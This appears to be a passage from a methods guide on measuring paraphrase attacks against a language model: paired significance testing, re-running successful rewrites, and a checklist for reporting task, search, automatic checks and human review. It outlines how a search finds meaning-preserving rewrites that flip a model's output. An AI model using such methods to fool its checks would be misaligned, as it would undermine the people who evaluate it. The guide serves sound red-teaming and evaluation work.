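All the tests use the same reports, so the tester can compare their results report by report. Suppose that, of n = 200 reports, 28 changed with both the search and the paraphrases, 32 only with the search, and 6 only with the paraphrases. The search leads by (32 − 6)/200, or 13 percentage points. With b = 32 and c = 6, the standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, or about 2.9 points. The 95% interval for the lead is about 7 to 19 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

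The tester should also confirm each of the 60 successes by running the original and the rewrite again, perhaps 20 times each. If the model fails on 14 runs with the rewrite and 1 with the original, the rewording almost certainly matters. If it fails on 2 with the rewrite and 1 with the original, the wrong answer found in the search may have been due to chance. The tester shouldn't count the run from the search, because the search selected the rewrite for its wrong answer on that run.

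### What a report should state

A reader who learns only that an attack succeeded 60% of the time can't tell whether the model is fragile or the filter is loose. The report should state:

- **Task and model:** the target model's version and settings, how the tester chose the documents, and how many the tester excluded because the model got the original wrong.
- **Definition:** what a rewrite has to preserve, what it may change, and why that suits the task.
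- **Rewriting:** who or what wrote the rewrites, the full instructions, how much text changed at a time, and whether the rewriter saw the whole document.
- **Search:** the maximum number of candidates per document, the feedback the search received, and when it stopped.
- **Automatic checks:** each method and threshold, whether the search could see the results, and how often the check rejected faithful controls and accepted faulty ones at each range of lengths.
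- **Human review:** how many people read each text, their relevant expertise, the exact questions, who saw the original, how the tester sampled the texts, and how often reviewers agreed before discussion.
- **Reviewer errors:** results on originals, identical pairs, faithful rewrites and planted errors.
- **Counts:** how many documents the tester attacked, how many outputs changed, how many rewrites passed the automatic checks, and how many reviewers read and approved.
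- **Comparisons:** results for repeated runs on the unchanged text and for ordinary paraphrases, with the same number of attempts as the search.
- **Uncertainty:** confidence intervals, results by length, and how far the main figure moves if the reviewers missed more errors than the controls suggest.
- **Texts:** the originals, rewrites and outputs, including rejected rewrites. If the tester can't publish them all, a random sample is more informative than a selection of the best examples.
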